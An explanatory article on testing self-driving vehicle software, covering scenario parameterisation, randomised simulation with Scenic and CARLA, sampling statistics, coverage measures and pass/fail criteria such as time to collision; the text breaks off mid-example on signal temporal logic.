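# Testing self-driving software under random conditions, and retesting it before every update

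## What is being tested, and what counts as a test?

Software steers, accelerates and brakes a self-driving vehicle, and the developer keeps changing that software for as long as the vehicle is in service. Engineers collect recordings from the road, correct what went wrong and send the next version to the fleet, often wirelessly (an over-the-air update). Before sending it, they have to find out whether the new version copes with conditions that nobody picked by hand, such as low sun on a wet road with a cyclist coming the wrong way. They also have to check whether it still drives properly wherever the old version did. Much of this work happens in simulators, where a program can vary weather, light, road surface and traffic at random or search for combinations that cause trouble.

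How much such a test has to establish depends on who is responsible for the driving. Driving automation is usually graded from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) reserves the term automated driving system (ADS) for Levels 3 to 5, where the system performs the complete driving task, including avoiding crashes. At Level 2 (driver assistance), the car may steer and control its speed at the same time, but the human driver must remain fully engaged throughout, according to the definition in the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

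Whether a system is driver assistance or an ADS depends on whether a human driver must supervise it, not on how much of the driving it does. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a class of products, including Tesla's FSD (Supervised), that can drive a whole trip across a city while the driver watches and stays responsible. These products are still driver assistance. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel is an ADS even if it serves only a few districts. If the supervised car overlooks a pedestrian, an attentive driver may still brake, but the robotaxi has no driver to do so.

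Those few districts are part of the robotaxi's operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the developer intends it to drive. When the robotaxi company Waymo opened in Austin in March 2025, it started within a fixed boundary and widened it as data from local traffic came in. The ODD also determines what to test. A system that isn't meant to drive on snow doesn't need to be tested on how well it corners on snow, but it does need to be tested on how it responds if snow starts to fall during a trip.

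### One moment of driving

A robotaxi is travelling at 40 km/h on a wet street at dusk when a pedestrian steps off the kerb between two parked vans. Its cameras, lidar (ranging by laser) and radar all take new measurements, which overlap by design. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar supplies the three-dimensional shape of the scene, cameras supply the colours of traffic lights and the text on signs, and radar tracks velocity through heavy rain that obscures cameras.

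In the classical design, which Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, separate modules then work in sequence. Localisation matches the measurements against a detailed map to fix the car's position and heading. Perception turns the measurements into a list of objects (one pedestrian, two vans) with positions and velocities, and marks the drivable surface. Prediction forecasts where each road user will be over the next several seconds; the pedestrian may walk on or step back. Planning computes a trajectory for the car, here one that brakes and stays in lane. Control converts the trajectory into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. The cycle then repeats from the car's new position.

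Some of these modules follow rules that an engineer wrote, while others are neural networks whose numerical weights were set by training on examples. According to *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (Jiang, Sun and Zheng, 2025), a review of 122 studies, perception and prediction rely heavily on learned models, while planning and control are often rule-based programs.

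Newer systems have moved that border outwards. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of Tesla's FSD (2024) replaced the entire chain, from camera images to the movement of the controls, with a single network, a design engineers call end-to-end. This removed thousands of lines of hand-written code. Waymo's design is one of the mixtures that *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) classes as hybrid. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text) that interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. Both feed a decoder that forecasts other road users' behaviour and generates trajectories for the car. A separate onboard layer then checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo calls that layer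 AI-based too, so retraining could presumably change the checks as well as the driving. This is Waymo's description of its own product, and outsiders cannot inspect the software.

Separate modules give a tester something to examine between the sensors and the steering. An engineer can check that perception reported a pedestrian, and then check that the planner braked for the reported pedestrian. If a single network outputs only steering and acceleration, the engineer mostly has to judge the driving itself. Waymo keeps explicit representations of objects and road elements inside its otherwise learned model, and gives safety checks, simulation and evaluation as the reasons.

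### From a sentence to something a simulator can run

No simulator can run the scenario "a pedestrian crosses in the rain", because it doesn't specify how fast the pedestrian walks, how hard it rains or where the car is. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) defines a scenario as the development of at least two scenes over time, including its actions, events and goals. A scene is the state of the surroundings and everyone in them at one instant.

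Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposed three levels of scenario description that the field still uses. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, using a vocabulary that experts have agreed on. A logical scenario replaces those words with parameters and gives each parameter a range. It can also include probability distributions over the ranges and conditions that relate parameters to each other. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter. In their example, a car follows a truck round a motorway curve. The logical scenario represents the lanes by their width, the curve by its radius, and "follows" by the condition that the truck's position along the lane is greater than the car's.

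The pedestrian in the rain goes the same way. The numbers here are invented for illustration:

| Parameter | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 20–50 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Rainfall | 1–20 mm per hour | 8 mm per hour |
| Grip between tyre and road (friction coefficient) | 0.4–0.7, lower in heavier rain | 0.5 |
| Walking speed | 0.5–2.5 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| Distance to the pedestrian at the first step | 10–60 m | 28 m |

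*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) uses *L* for the logical scenario and *C_L* for the set of all concrete scenarios inside it. Generating tests means choosing members of *C_L*. The set is infinite because the ranges are continuous. Even a coarse grid of ten values for each of the five parameters has 100,000 points before the condition on grip removes some. In some of these scenarios, no driver could stop in time. For example, a car at 50 km/h on a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.4 needs about 25 metres to stop with the brakes already fully on, so it can't stop for a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead.

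The ODD largely determines which parameters appear in the scenarios. Menzel and colleagues note that a system for motorways needs terms for weather, while one that parks cars inside a garage may not. Scenarios can also come from recorded drives, so one difficult moment on the road can lead to many related tests. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes how analysts can identify concrete scenarios in a recording of a real motorway drive and assign each to the logical scenario whose ranges contain its values, or create a new logical scenario if none fits.

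*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes two senses of "concrete", one for scenarios that fix trajectories and one for scenarios that fix attributes. The table above fixes attributes, such as a walking speed and a distance. If a tester instead fixes the pedestrian's full path in advance, the simulated pedestrian follows that path even when the car has stopped across it.

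A concrete scenario is only part of a test. *Fundamental Considerations* follows an international standard in defining a test case as a scenario together with criteria for passing and failing. Menzel and colleagues likewise require a description of the system's expected behaviour, including the variation that the tester will accept. These criteria are hard enough to write for driving that they need separate treatment.

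### Where a test can run

Log replay feeds the new software the sensor data from a real drive. The data include the effects of real rain on the lenses, so replay is a useful check on perception. Engineers can see whether the new version detects a pedestrian in the recording, and how early. Replay is a weak test of driving because the recording doesn't change when the software acts differently. If the new version brakes a second earlier than the car did on the original drive, the next frames still show the street from a place where the car would no longer be. The surrounding traffic doesn't react to the car either, which is why Waymo calls replay insufficient.

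In closed-loop simulation, the software's commands move a simulated car, the simulator computes what happens next, and other road users can respond. Testers can repeat a run, change one parameter, or stage a collision without hurting anyone. Simulators differ in how much of the driving system they test. The University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), a blog post by Simon Burton, who headed vehicle systems safety at the parts supplier Bosch, distinguishes simulating the physics of a sensor, simulating the input to perception (such as synthetic video), and simulating only an abstract traffic situation for the decision software. The last kind does not test whether the cameras would have picked out a pedestrian. Waymo's simulator produces synthetic camera and lidar data from real scenes, and its engineers can change the weather or time of day with a text prompt. The value of all these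 tests depends on how closely the simulated rain, tyres and people match real ones, a problem known as the reality gap.

A test track removes part of that doubt because the car, the brakes and the wet asphalt are real, although a dummy stands in for the pedestrian. But somebody has to set up every run, and the track contains only the hazards they thought to include.

Testing on public roads exposes the software to hazards that nobody thought of. Waymo claims that no amount of simulation or supervised driving can replace miles driven with no human in charge. It has an interest in that claim because it has more than 200 million such miles to advertise. Burton, who had no driverless fleet to promote, takes the related view that some testing in real vehicles will always be necessary, because simulation and other controlled methods suit dangers that engineers already know and do less to show resilience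 against unknown ones.

Burton calculates how far a self-driving car must drive without a collision to support the claim, with 95% confidence, that it does at least as well as the average in German crash statistics, which is 3.85 million km between collisions. If collisions happen at random at a constant rate, a car that only just matches the average has a chance of *e*^(−*d*/3.85) of driving *d* million kilometres without one. That chance falls to 5% when *d* is about three times 3.85, which gives Burton's figure of 11.6 million km. He adds that every change to the software means starting again from zero, so a developer who updates the fleet several times a year cannot rely on road testing alone.

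Regulators now ask for a combination of virtual, track and real-world testing. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) summarises a draft that requires all three, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the first global rules for automated driving systems, adopted in June, include a shared validation method.

### Regression testing, in a web shop and in a car

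A regression is behaviour that was right in the old version of a program and is wrong in the new one. Consider a web shop that sells three mugs at 9.99 each and adds 20% tax. The tax on 29.97 is 5.99 after rounding, so the customer pays 35.96. A developer then decides to show the tax on each line of the invoice, and so rounds it for each mug separately. The tax is now 2.00 per mug and the total is 35.97, which is 0.01 too high. A regression test is one that developers rerun after a change to catch such errors. Here, it places the same order, compares the total with 35.96 and fails. Good practice is to add a regression test for every bug fixed, so the collection grows over the years.

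The mug test works because one exact answer exists, the same order always gives the same total, and a developer can trace which tests touch the rounding code. Jiang and colleagues argue that these conditions don't hold for robot software. They study systems built on ROS, the Robot Operating System, a framework in which separate programs for tasks such as perception and planning exchange messages. Of the 122 studies they reviewed, 88 concern traditional software, so their list of difficulties is better read as a reasoned argument than as measurements on cars.

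Driving has no single correct output to test against. A car that stops three metres short of a pedestrian and one that stops four metres short may both have driven well, and what counts as right changes with the situation. The same test may also give different results each time, because messages between the programs can arrive in a different order. Jiang and colleagues also attribute this variation to components that keep learning while they operate, and give a small wheeled robot as an example. That seems less relevant to a robotaxi like Waymo's, because the company says it retrains its software and tests the improved version before putting it on the road.

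They also argue that a small edit in one module can spread through perception, planning and control, whereas conventional methods rest on the assumption that its effects stay local. Nebot and Berrio Perez praise the modular design for letting engineers replace components independently. The two claims are in tension, but both can be true. An engineer can swap in a new perception module without touching the planner, but the planner then receives different errors from the ones it was tuned for. Tracing the code helps little here, because slightly different lighting can change how the car behaves even when the software executes exactly the same lines.

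The order for three mugs will be as good a test in ten years as it is today, but recorded drives and simulation logs become outdated. Jiang and colleagues point out that these recordings and logs may have to change as the software does. A recording contains only what the car's sensors captured along the path that an old version of the software drove, so it has no data from a lidar fitted later.

Their list includes two further difficulties that are hard to address together. Very small violations matter in driving, so the tests have to be fine-grained, but each test takes a lot of computing time. If a simulator needs 20 seconds for one crossing pedestrian, a single machine would need 23 days to run the grid of 100,000 concrete scenarios, which covers only one sentence of the catalogue.

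## How does a program generate random driving conditions?

Simulating every combination of conditions on even a coarse grid takes weeks for a scenario with one pedestrian crossing the road, so test generators usually run only a sample. An engineer specifies which conditions may vary and how likely each value should be. A program then draws values at random, discards combinations that can't occur, runs the rest in a simulator, and stores whatever an engineer needs to repeat a run.

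### Choosing what may vary

For the wet street at dusk, the engineer might vary the rain, fog, sun angle and road friction, as well as the positions and speeds of other road users. The engineer can also vary the noise in the car's sensors, such as the random error in each distance that the lidar measures. Each parameter needs a range and a distribution. A uniform distribution makes all values in the range equally likely, while a normal distribution concentrates them around a typical value.

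Even rain takes some care to specify. ASAM's *Environment actors*, part of an industry standard for describing scenarios, has separate fields for air, rain, snow, wind, fog and clouds. ASAM expresses fog as the distance visible light carries, and cloud cover on a scale from 0 to 8, so an engineer can compare both with weather records. In CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, rain, puddles and cloudiness each run from 0 to 100, according to the documentation of Scenic, a language for writing scenarios. A rain value of 40 doesn't mean 40 mm per hour, so anyone who wants to simulate a real city's rainfall has to work out the conversion.

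According to CARLA's *1st. World and client*, changing the weather affects what the cameras record but not the physics. The tyres grip as well in heavy rain as on a dry road unless the engineer lowers the friction separately. In another simulator, monoDrive, heavier rain also weakens the lidar signal. "Passed in heavy rain" can therefore mean that the cameras worked, or that both the cameras and lidar did, but it doesn't show that the car could stop on a wet road.

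### A short scenario program

*Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a programming language in which a program defines a probability distribution over traffic scenes and what the road users do next. Each run draws one case from that distribution. The program below, written for illustration, puts the pedestrian into CARLA.

```
param map = localPath('Town05.xodr')
param carla_map = 'Town05'
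model scenic.simulators.carla.model

param weather = Uniform('ClearSunset', 'WetSunset', 'HardRainSunset')

behavior StepOut(gap, speed):
    while (distance from self to ego) > gap:
        wait
    take SetWalkingDirectionAction(self.heading), SetWalkingSpeedAction(speed)

lane = Uniform(*network.lanes)
spot = new OrientedPoint on lane.centerline

ego = new Car following roadDirection from spot for Range(-80, -60),
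    with behavior FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=Range(6, 14))

new Pedestrian right of spot by 4,
    facing 90 deg relative to spot,
    with regionContainedIn None,
    with behavior StepOut(Range(10, 50), Range(0.5, 2.5))

require (distance to intersection) > 80
terminate after 20 seconds
```

`Uniform` picks a random item from a list, here one of three kinds of weather and one of the map's lanes. `Range` draws a random number between two limits. The car (`ego`) starts 60 to 80 metres before a random spot. The pedestrian stands 4 metres to the right of that spot, waits until the car is between 10 and 50 metres away, and then walks across at 0.5 to 2.5 metres per second. `regionContainedIn None` lifts the default rule that pedestrians start on a pavement or a crossing. `FollowLaneBehavior` is a stand-in driver that keeps to its lane and doesn't brake for people. In a real test, the automated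 driving system replaces it.

CARLA's tutorial *Scenic* builds a similar program, in which a car ahead brakes for a rubbish bin. Once started, the program generates new variations until someone stops it.

### Throwing away the impossible

The `require` line is a constraint that the car must start more than 80 metres from any junction. Scenic also applies constraints automatically, such as rejecting scenes in which two objects overlap. Fremont and colleagues point out that without such constraints, placing a dozen cars uniformly at random produces cars that face sideways or overlap.

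The program uses rejection sampling. It draws all the values, checks every constraint, and if any constraint fails, discards all the values and draws again. The accepted draws follow the original distribution restricted to the permitted cases. For example, if a program draws *x* uniformly between 0 and 1 and requires *x* > 0.5, the accepted values are uniform between 0.5 and 1.

Rejection can be slow when few draws qualify, and it never ends if none can. Fremont and colleagues report that all the reasonable scenarios they tried needed at most several hundred attempts, which took a few seconds. Before drawing, they also remove regions where no draw could qualify. For example, a car that must reach a junction within 5 seconds and can't exceed 20 metres per second has to start within 100 metres of it, so the program can skip positions further away. This pruning could reduce the number of attempts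 by a factor of three or more.

Constraints can shift a distribution in unintended ways. Suppose half of all draws have heavy rain, friction is uniform between 0.4 and 0.8 regardless of the rain, and a constraint rejects heavy rain with friction above 0.6. This removes half of the heavy-rain draws and none of the light-rain draws, so heavy rain ends up in a third of the accepted scenarios instead of half. To keep it at half, the engineer can draw the rain first and then draw friction from a range that depends on the rain.

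Scenic can also enforce constraints while a simulation is running and discard the run if it breaks one. This is useful for making events happen in a particular order, but it can hide failures. If the engineer requires that nothing touches a parked van, the program discards every run in which the software drives into the van. According to Scenic's *Command-Line Options*, the option that sets the number of simulations doesn't count rejected ones. A more detailed output setting prints the reason for each rejection, and these reasons seem worth keeping with the results.

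Some scenarios pass all these checks but still leave the car no room to stop. The pass criteria determine whether such a run counts against the software.

### Repeating a run

A computer's random numbers come from a formula, and the starting value, called the seed, determines the whole sequence. A Scenic program run again with the same seed generates the same scenarios. CARLA's background traffic has its own random generator, and CARLA's *Python API reference* lists a separate seed for it. An engineer who stores only Scenic's seed may therefore get the same pedestrian among different cars.

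A seed can also stop reproducing a failure when the program changes. If someone adds a parameter near the top of the program, every later draw takes a different number from the sequence. Storing the drawn values as well as the seed avoids this.

Draws made during the simulation are harder to repeat. In one example by Fremont and colleagues, a simulated car brakes when a pedestrian comes close, with a slightly different braking strength drawn at every time step. If a new version of the driving software makes that car brake for longer, the simulation uses more random numbers, which changes every later draw from the same generator. Two versions started from the same seed can therefore meet different traffic. Engineers comparing versions can avoid this by drawing all the random values before the run begins.

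### Adding rain and fog to a recording

Engineers can also alter data from a real drive instead of building a scene from nothing. To add fog, a program blends each camera pixel with a grey fog colour, using more of the fog colour for more distant objects. The fraction of the original light that remains after a distance *d* is *t* = *e*^(−*βd*), where *β* describes the density of the fog. The new pixel is *t* times the old one plus (1 − *t*) times the fog colour. If visibility is defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, *β* is about 3 divided by the visibility. At a visibility of 60 metres, *β* is about 0.05 per metre, and a pedestrian 28 metres away keeps about 25% of the original contrast.

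A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, out and back. If laser light fades at the same rate, only about 6% of the normal echo returns from that pedestrian. The program deletes the points whose echo would be too weak for the sensor to detect, and adds false points close to the car, where droplets reflect the beam. For rain, it can draw streaks across the camera image and delete or displace lidar points at random. An engineer can turn one clear drive into hundreds of foggy ones by choosing a random visibility for each copy, then measure how close the car gets before the software detects the pedestrian. The pedestrian's true position is the same in every copy, so nobody has to label the data again.

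But the altered data contain only the effects that someone modelled. Blending pixels doesn't add drops on the lens, spray behind a lorry or reflections of headlights on the asphalt. The sharp shadows of a sunny day remain under the artificial rain, and the people in the recording walk and drive as they did in dry weather. The program must also add the same fog to the camera and lidar data, because otherwise the software receives a combination that no weather produces. As with any log replay, even a perfect imitation of fog would test how well the software detects things, not how it drives.

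### One pedestrian, two road surfaces

The arithmetic of random testing is easiest to see in a case that needs no simulator. A car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) starts braking 0.5 seconds after a pedestrian appears. With *v* for speed, *t* for the delay, *μ* for friction and *g* for gravity (9.81 m/s²), the stopping distance is

*s* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*μg*).

The car covers 6.9 metres during the delay. Braking takes another 12.3 metres at a friction coefficient of 0.8, roughly that of dry asphalt, or 24.6 metres at 0.4. The total stopping distances are about 19 and 32 metres.

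A program could draw the distance to the pedestrian uniformly from 10 to 50 metres. If the pedestrian stays in the lane, the car hits them whenever the distance is shorter than *s*, so the chance of a collision is (*s* − 10)/40, which is about 23% at a friction of 0.8 and 54% at 0.4. If the program also draws friction uniformly between these two values, the overall chance is 35%.

A real system has no formula like this, so engineers estimate the percentage by counting collisions in random runs (a Monte Carlo estimate). With *n* runs and a true collision rate *p*, the standard error of the estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 1,000 runs at a friction of 0.8, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, so about 95% of such experiments would give an estimate between 20.5% and 25.7%.

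Testing a grid of distances instead, at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres, gives a collision rate of 20% at the higher friction and 60% at the lower. These rates depend on where the grid points lie. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that finer steps require more tests, while coarser steps cover less of the parameter space. It adds that generalising from a grid to the values in between relies on the behaviour changing smoothly from one step to the next. In this example, the distance left when the car stops changes smoothly, but the result switches from "no collision" to "collision" at a single point. It is much less certain that a learned perception system's behaviour changes smoothly between two levels of fog.

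### Exploring conditions or estimating risk

The 23% depends on the engineer's choice to draw distances from 10 to 50 metres, so it isn't a forecast for any real street. If the upper limit were 100 metres, the figure would fall to 10% with no change to the car. A uniform distribution is useful for exploring conditions because it produces as many runs at the dangerous distances between 10 and 20 metres as at the easy ones between 40 and 50, no matter how rare the dangerous ones are in real traffic.

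To estimate risk, the engineer needs distributions fitted to real traffic. Suppose 90% of such crossings in recordings happen on roads with a friction of 0.8 and 10% on roads with 0.4 (invented figures). If the distances stay uniform for simplicity, the collision rate is 0.9 × 23% + 0.1 × 54%, or about 26%. This rate is per crossing, so *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation* includes a step that estimates how many times per hour of driving the system will meet each scenario. If a pedestrian steps out like this once in 1,000 hours, a rate of 26% means one collision in about 3,800 hours.

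Driving conditions are often correlated, so a program shouldn't fit each parameter separately. Drivers tend to slow down in heavy rain, for example, and a program that draws speed and rain independently will generate too many fast cars in heavy rain. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of research on testing, carried out with industry practitioners, recommends learning the joint distribution of the parameters. The method it describes looks up real examples of a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, learns how their parameters vary together, and uses that to generate new variations. The practitioners considered this highly relevant, but the review found only one study to support the recommendation, and it lists complex correlations and nonlinear relationships as obstacles. Thousands of hours of recordings may also contain hardly any rare cases, such as pedestrians who step out 12 metres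 ahead, so the fitted distribution is least reliable for the conditions that cause most of the collisions.

One program can use both kinds of distribution. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) gives the example of bumper-to-bumper traffic, where the gaps between cars follow a chosen distribution while the location is uniform over all three-lane roads in a city.

Choosing locations uniformly at random from a map can be a poor way to explore it. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that random routes are unlikely to cover roundabouts sufficiently. If one junction in a hundred is a roundabout, there is a 37% chance that 100 randomly chosen junctions include none. An engineer can avoid this by randomly choosing a type of junction first, then a junction of that type.

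### Rare failures and long lists of parameters

Plain random testing works well for the pedestrian because collisions are common. With *n* runs and a true failure rate of *p*, the standard error as a fraction of the true rate is √((1 − *p*)/(*np*)). Reducing it to 10% takes about 330 runs when *p* is 23%, but about 100 million when *p* is one in a million. That many are needed because 100 million runs contain about 100 failures, and a count of 100 typically varies by about 10 from one experiment to the next.

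*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) reports about 20 seconds per simulation. At that speed, 100 million runs would take one machine 63 years, or a thousand machines 23 days, and the next software version would need the same number of runs again. Putting an upper limit on the failure rate takes fewer runs than estimating it. By the same reasoning as Burton's calculation for road tests, three million runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. Both run counts assume that the draws follow the real distribution of driving conditions. Guided search, which steers the draws towards conditions likely to cause failures, exists largely because random testing needs so many runs.

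The main advantage of random sampling over a grid is that the error formula doesn't include the number of parameters. A grid with only five values for each of ten parameters has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations, which would take more than six years to run at 20 seconds each.

Engineers can shrink the grid by using a pairwise covering array, a list of tests that includes every combination of values for any two parameters at least once. Ten parameters with five values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125. Each test includes 45 of these combinations, one per pair, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can include them all.

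A list that covers every pair of values can still miss combinations of three. A car might handle low sun on a wet road, a cyclist on a wet road, and a cyclist in low sun, but fail when all three coincide. There are 15,000 combinations of three values, and a list of 40 tests can contain at most 4,800 of them, less than a third. Covering them all raises the minimum to 125 tests and still leaves out some combinations of four. The tests also skip values between the five chosen levels. Engineers can't use the results to estimate how often the car would fail in real traffic, because the tests don't reflect how often each combination occurs there.

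Constraints on which conditions can occur together complicate the list further. If heavy rain rules out high friction, the program that builds the array must leave that pair out of every test.

### Measuring coverage

After a few thousand random runs, someone will ask what they have missed. Engineers answer with a coverage criterion, a rule for deciding whether a set of tests exercises the system sufficiently, as *STADA* (2026) puts the idea. The usual method is to divide each parameter into bins and count how many bins the tests have reached. The result depends heavily on what the engineer counts. For ten parameters with five bins each, 100 uniform random tests give these averages:

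| What the engineer counts | Number of combinations | Share that 100 random tests reach |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 50 | practically 100% |
| Pairs of values | 1,125 | 98% |
| Triples of values | 15,000 | 55% |
| All ten values together | 9,765,625 | 0.001% |

A particular combination of *k* values has a 1/5^*k* chance of appearing in any one test, so the probability that 100 tests all miss it is (1 − 1/5^*k*)^100. Random tests cover most pairs quickly, but the last few take much longer. An engineer would need about 250 random tests to be 95% sure of covering every pair, which a pairwise covering array guarantees.

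*Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies a weighted index of this type to five parameters and more than 1,000 simulated scenarios, and treats a value near 1 as a sign of diversity and completeness. Judging by the table, that interpretation is reliable only if the engineer also states which combinations the index counts and how wide the bins are.

*WM-Cov* (2026), which concerns simulators that generate interactive traffic with a learned model, mixes two of the rows. Its bins describe the ODD, the interaction between road users, the level of risk, the behaviour, the kind of failure and whether the run is valid as evidence. For each of these dimensions *d*, coverage is the number of bins reached divided by the number of admissible bins. The overall figure is

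Cov = *α* Σ *w_d* Cov_*d* + (1 − *α*) Cov_pair,

where the weights *w_d* add up to 1, Cov_pair is the coverage of selected pairs of dimensions, and *α* sets the balance. If a set of tests reaches every single bin but only 60% of the pairs, its coverage is 92% with *α* = 0.8 and 68% with *α* = 0.2. The kind of failure is an odd thing to include, since software that never fails in some particular way would leave that bin empty however thoroughly an engineer tested it.

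Coverage is worth measuring for more than weather and speeds. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) distinguishes coverage of scenarios, situations and requirements. *STADA* measures coverage of formal requirements that extend over time, so a pedestrian stepping into the road and then turning back can count separately from either action alone.

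Chang and colleagues measured coverage of traffic situations. Their generator combines types of road user, manoeuvres and relative positions, giving more than a million combinations with up to three other road users. For one car, two other vehicles and a pedestrian, they listed 3,232 feasible situations and selected 100. They described each situation by seven attributes, such as "turning left" or "ahead", and defined the distance between two situations as the number of attributes that differ. To make the selection, they repeatedly added the situation furthest from those already chosen.

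After the selection, every remaining situation differed from its nearest selected neighbour in at most two attributes. The 100 selected situations also contained every manoeuvre, every relative position of the other vehicles and every combination of the two. This is efficient, but situations that differ in only two of the seven attributes can require quite different driving. For example, a vehicle going straight ahead of the car and one turning left from the opposite lane differ in exactly two. Chang and colleagues also found that these common scenarios lack extremes, such as a leading vehicle braking with full force, so they added 27 near-accident scenarios based on collision reports from California. Their measure had therefore reached 100% while situations that had already led to real crashes were still missing.

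Coverage can also describe the situations a fleet has encountered on the road. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses 90,000 scenes of 5 to 15 seconds from self-driving vehicles, supplied by the developer Nuro. The researchers classify the scenes by 68 types of conflict, such as a vehicle turning across another's path, taken from a large US study of human drivers. A person needs 10 to 15 minutes to label one scene, so labelling them all would take at least 15,000 hours. The researchers therefore trained a vision-language model on 8,000 labelled scenes, used it to label 80,000 more, and trained a much smaller network on those labels. The smaller network uses data that the car's perception software has already computed, and takes 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 seconds for the large model.

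On 2,000 test scenes, the small network averaged an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the large model. F1 combines the share of reported conflicts that are real with the share of real conflicts that the network reports, and a perfect score is 1. The reference labels came mostly from an automated tool designed by experts, so the score partly measures agreement between programs.

About 18% of the conflicts that the small network detected were false. These errors matter little for a common type of conflict with thousands of examples, but if a type appears only once in 90,000 scenes, a single error is enough to wrongly mark it as covered. It is worth having an engineer watch those few scenes.

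## How does a test decide that the car drove badly?

After each simulated run, a program applies a rule, called the test oracle, to decide whether the car passed. Driving has no exact answer like the web shop's total of 35.96, and Simon Burton argues in the University of York blog post that nobody has a detailed specification of what the car should do under all possible conditions. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 practitioners and researchers for *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* and list more comprehensive test criteria among the field's unmet needs.

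A test's oracle, which decides whether the car drove badly, can be wrong in two ways. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* calls these false rejection, which means failing a car for something it could not have prevented, and false acceptance, which means passing a car that was merely lucky. For example, a car that drives through a green light at constant speed passes whether or not it noticed the light.

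### Why counting collisions isn't enough

Many tests check only for collisions, because a simulator can detect them easily. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, used this rule to test Autoware, an open-source automated driving system. They ran each test case three times, since the outcome can vary between runs, and counted the case as failed if any run ended in a collision. Autoware passed on 6 of the 14 driving skills tested. One of the six was handling a vehicle that strays into Autoware's lane while travelling in the same direction. None of the 36 cases for this skill ended in a collision, but the researchers classed Autoware's driving before the other vehicle entered its lane as aggressive in 51% of cases. Autoware also passed the test with vehicles cutting in, although it over-reacted in 81%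 of those cases.

The verdict also doesn't show how bad a failure was. Autoware failed both at unprotected left turns, where 2.6% of cases ended in a collision, and at handling pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk, where 79% did.

Some collisions are poor evidence about the software because no car could have stopped in time. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) places objects in the path of a car and checks whether braking at up to 8 m/s² would have prevented the crash. With half a second of warning, braking could not have prevented the crash in 22% of the samples from one dataset and 28% from another. Excluding these samples changed the measured improvements by at most 0.2 percentage points, presumably because an unavoidable crash counts equally against everything being compared. Excluding them matters more when the collision rate itself is the result.

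### Time to collision and minimum distance

To detect near misses, engineers use surrogate safety measures, which estimate how close a run came to a crash. The most common is time to collision (TTC), which *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces back to a 1972 paper by Hayward. It is the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present speeds:

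TTC = gap / (speed of the car − speed of the vehicle ahead).

A car doing 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) with a stationary van 28 metres ahead has a time to collision (TTC) of 2.5 seconds. If the car isn't closing the gap, engineers treat the TTC as infinite because there is no collision to predict. A run's score is its lowest TTC. *AgentDrive* (2026) classes anything below 0.5 seconds as unsafe and sets the near-miss limit at 1.0 second.

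Fixed limits like these fit some conditions better than others. To stop before a stationary obstacle, a car must start braking while the TTC is at least *v*/(2*μg*), where *v* is speed, *μ* is the friction coefficient and *g* is gravitational acceleration. At 40 km/h, that is 0.7 seconds when *μ* is 0.8 and 1.4 seconds when it is 0.4. A TTC of 1.0 second therefore leaves enough time to stop on dry asphalt but not on a slippery road. At 80 km/h, the car needs 1.4 seconds even on the dry road. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that, except for very low values, there is no consensus on which TTC is dangerous, and that many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. According to the paper, such measures can reliably rank events by severity but not estimate the absolute risk of a crash.

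TTC also misses some obvious dangers. If two cars travel at 108 km/h with 5 metres between them, their TTC is infinite because neither is gaining on the other. The minimum distance, the smallest gap during the run, catches this case. But 5 metres is a normal gap in a queue at walking pace, so distance alone isn't enough either. *From Words to Collisions* (2025) combines the two measures, and the oracle in *SimFusion* (2026) fails a run for a collision, too small a distance or a critical TTC.

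Some bad driving involves no danger of collision. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives the example of a car that parks across two spaces, which is incompetent driving even though the car's time to collision (TTC) is fine.

### Requirements that cover a whole run

Engineers can write more exact requirements in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about values that change over time. Its main operators are "always" and "eventually", each of which can have a time limit. "Stay at least 20 metres behind the vehicle ahead" becomes

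always (*d*(*t*) ≥ 20),

where *d*(*t*) is the distance in metres at time *t*. The formula also gives the run a score, its robustness *ρ*, which is the smallest margin at any moment:

*ρ* = min over *t* of (*d*(*t*) − 20).

Here are two invented runs, measured at four moments:

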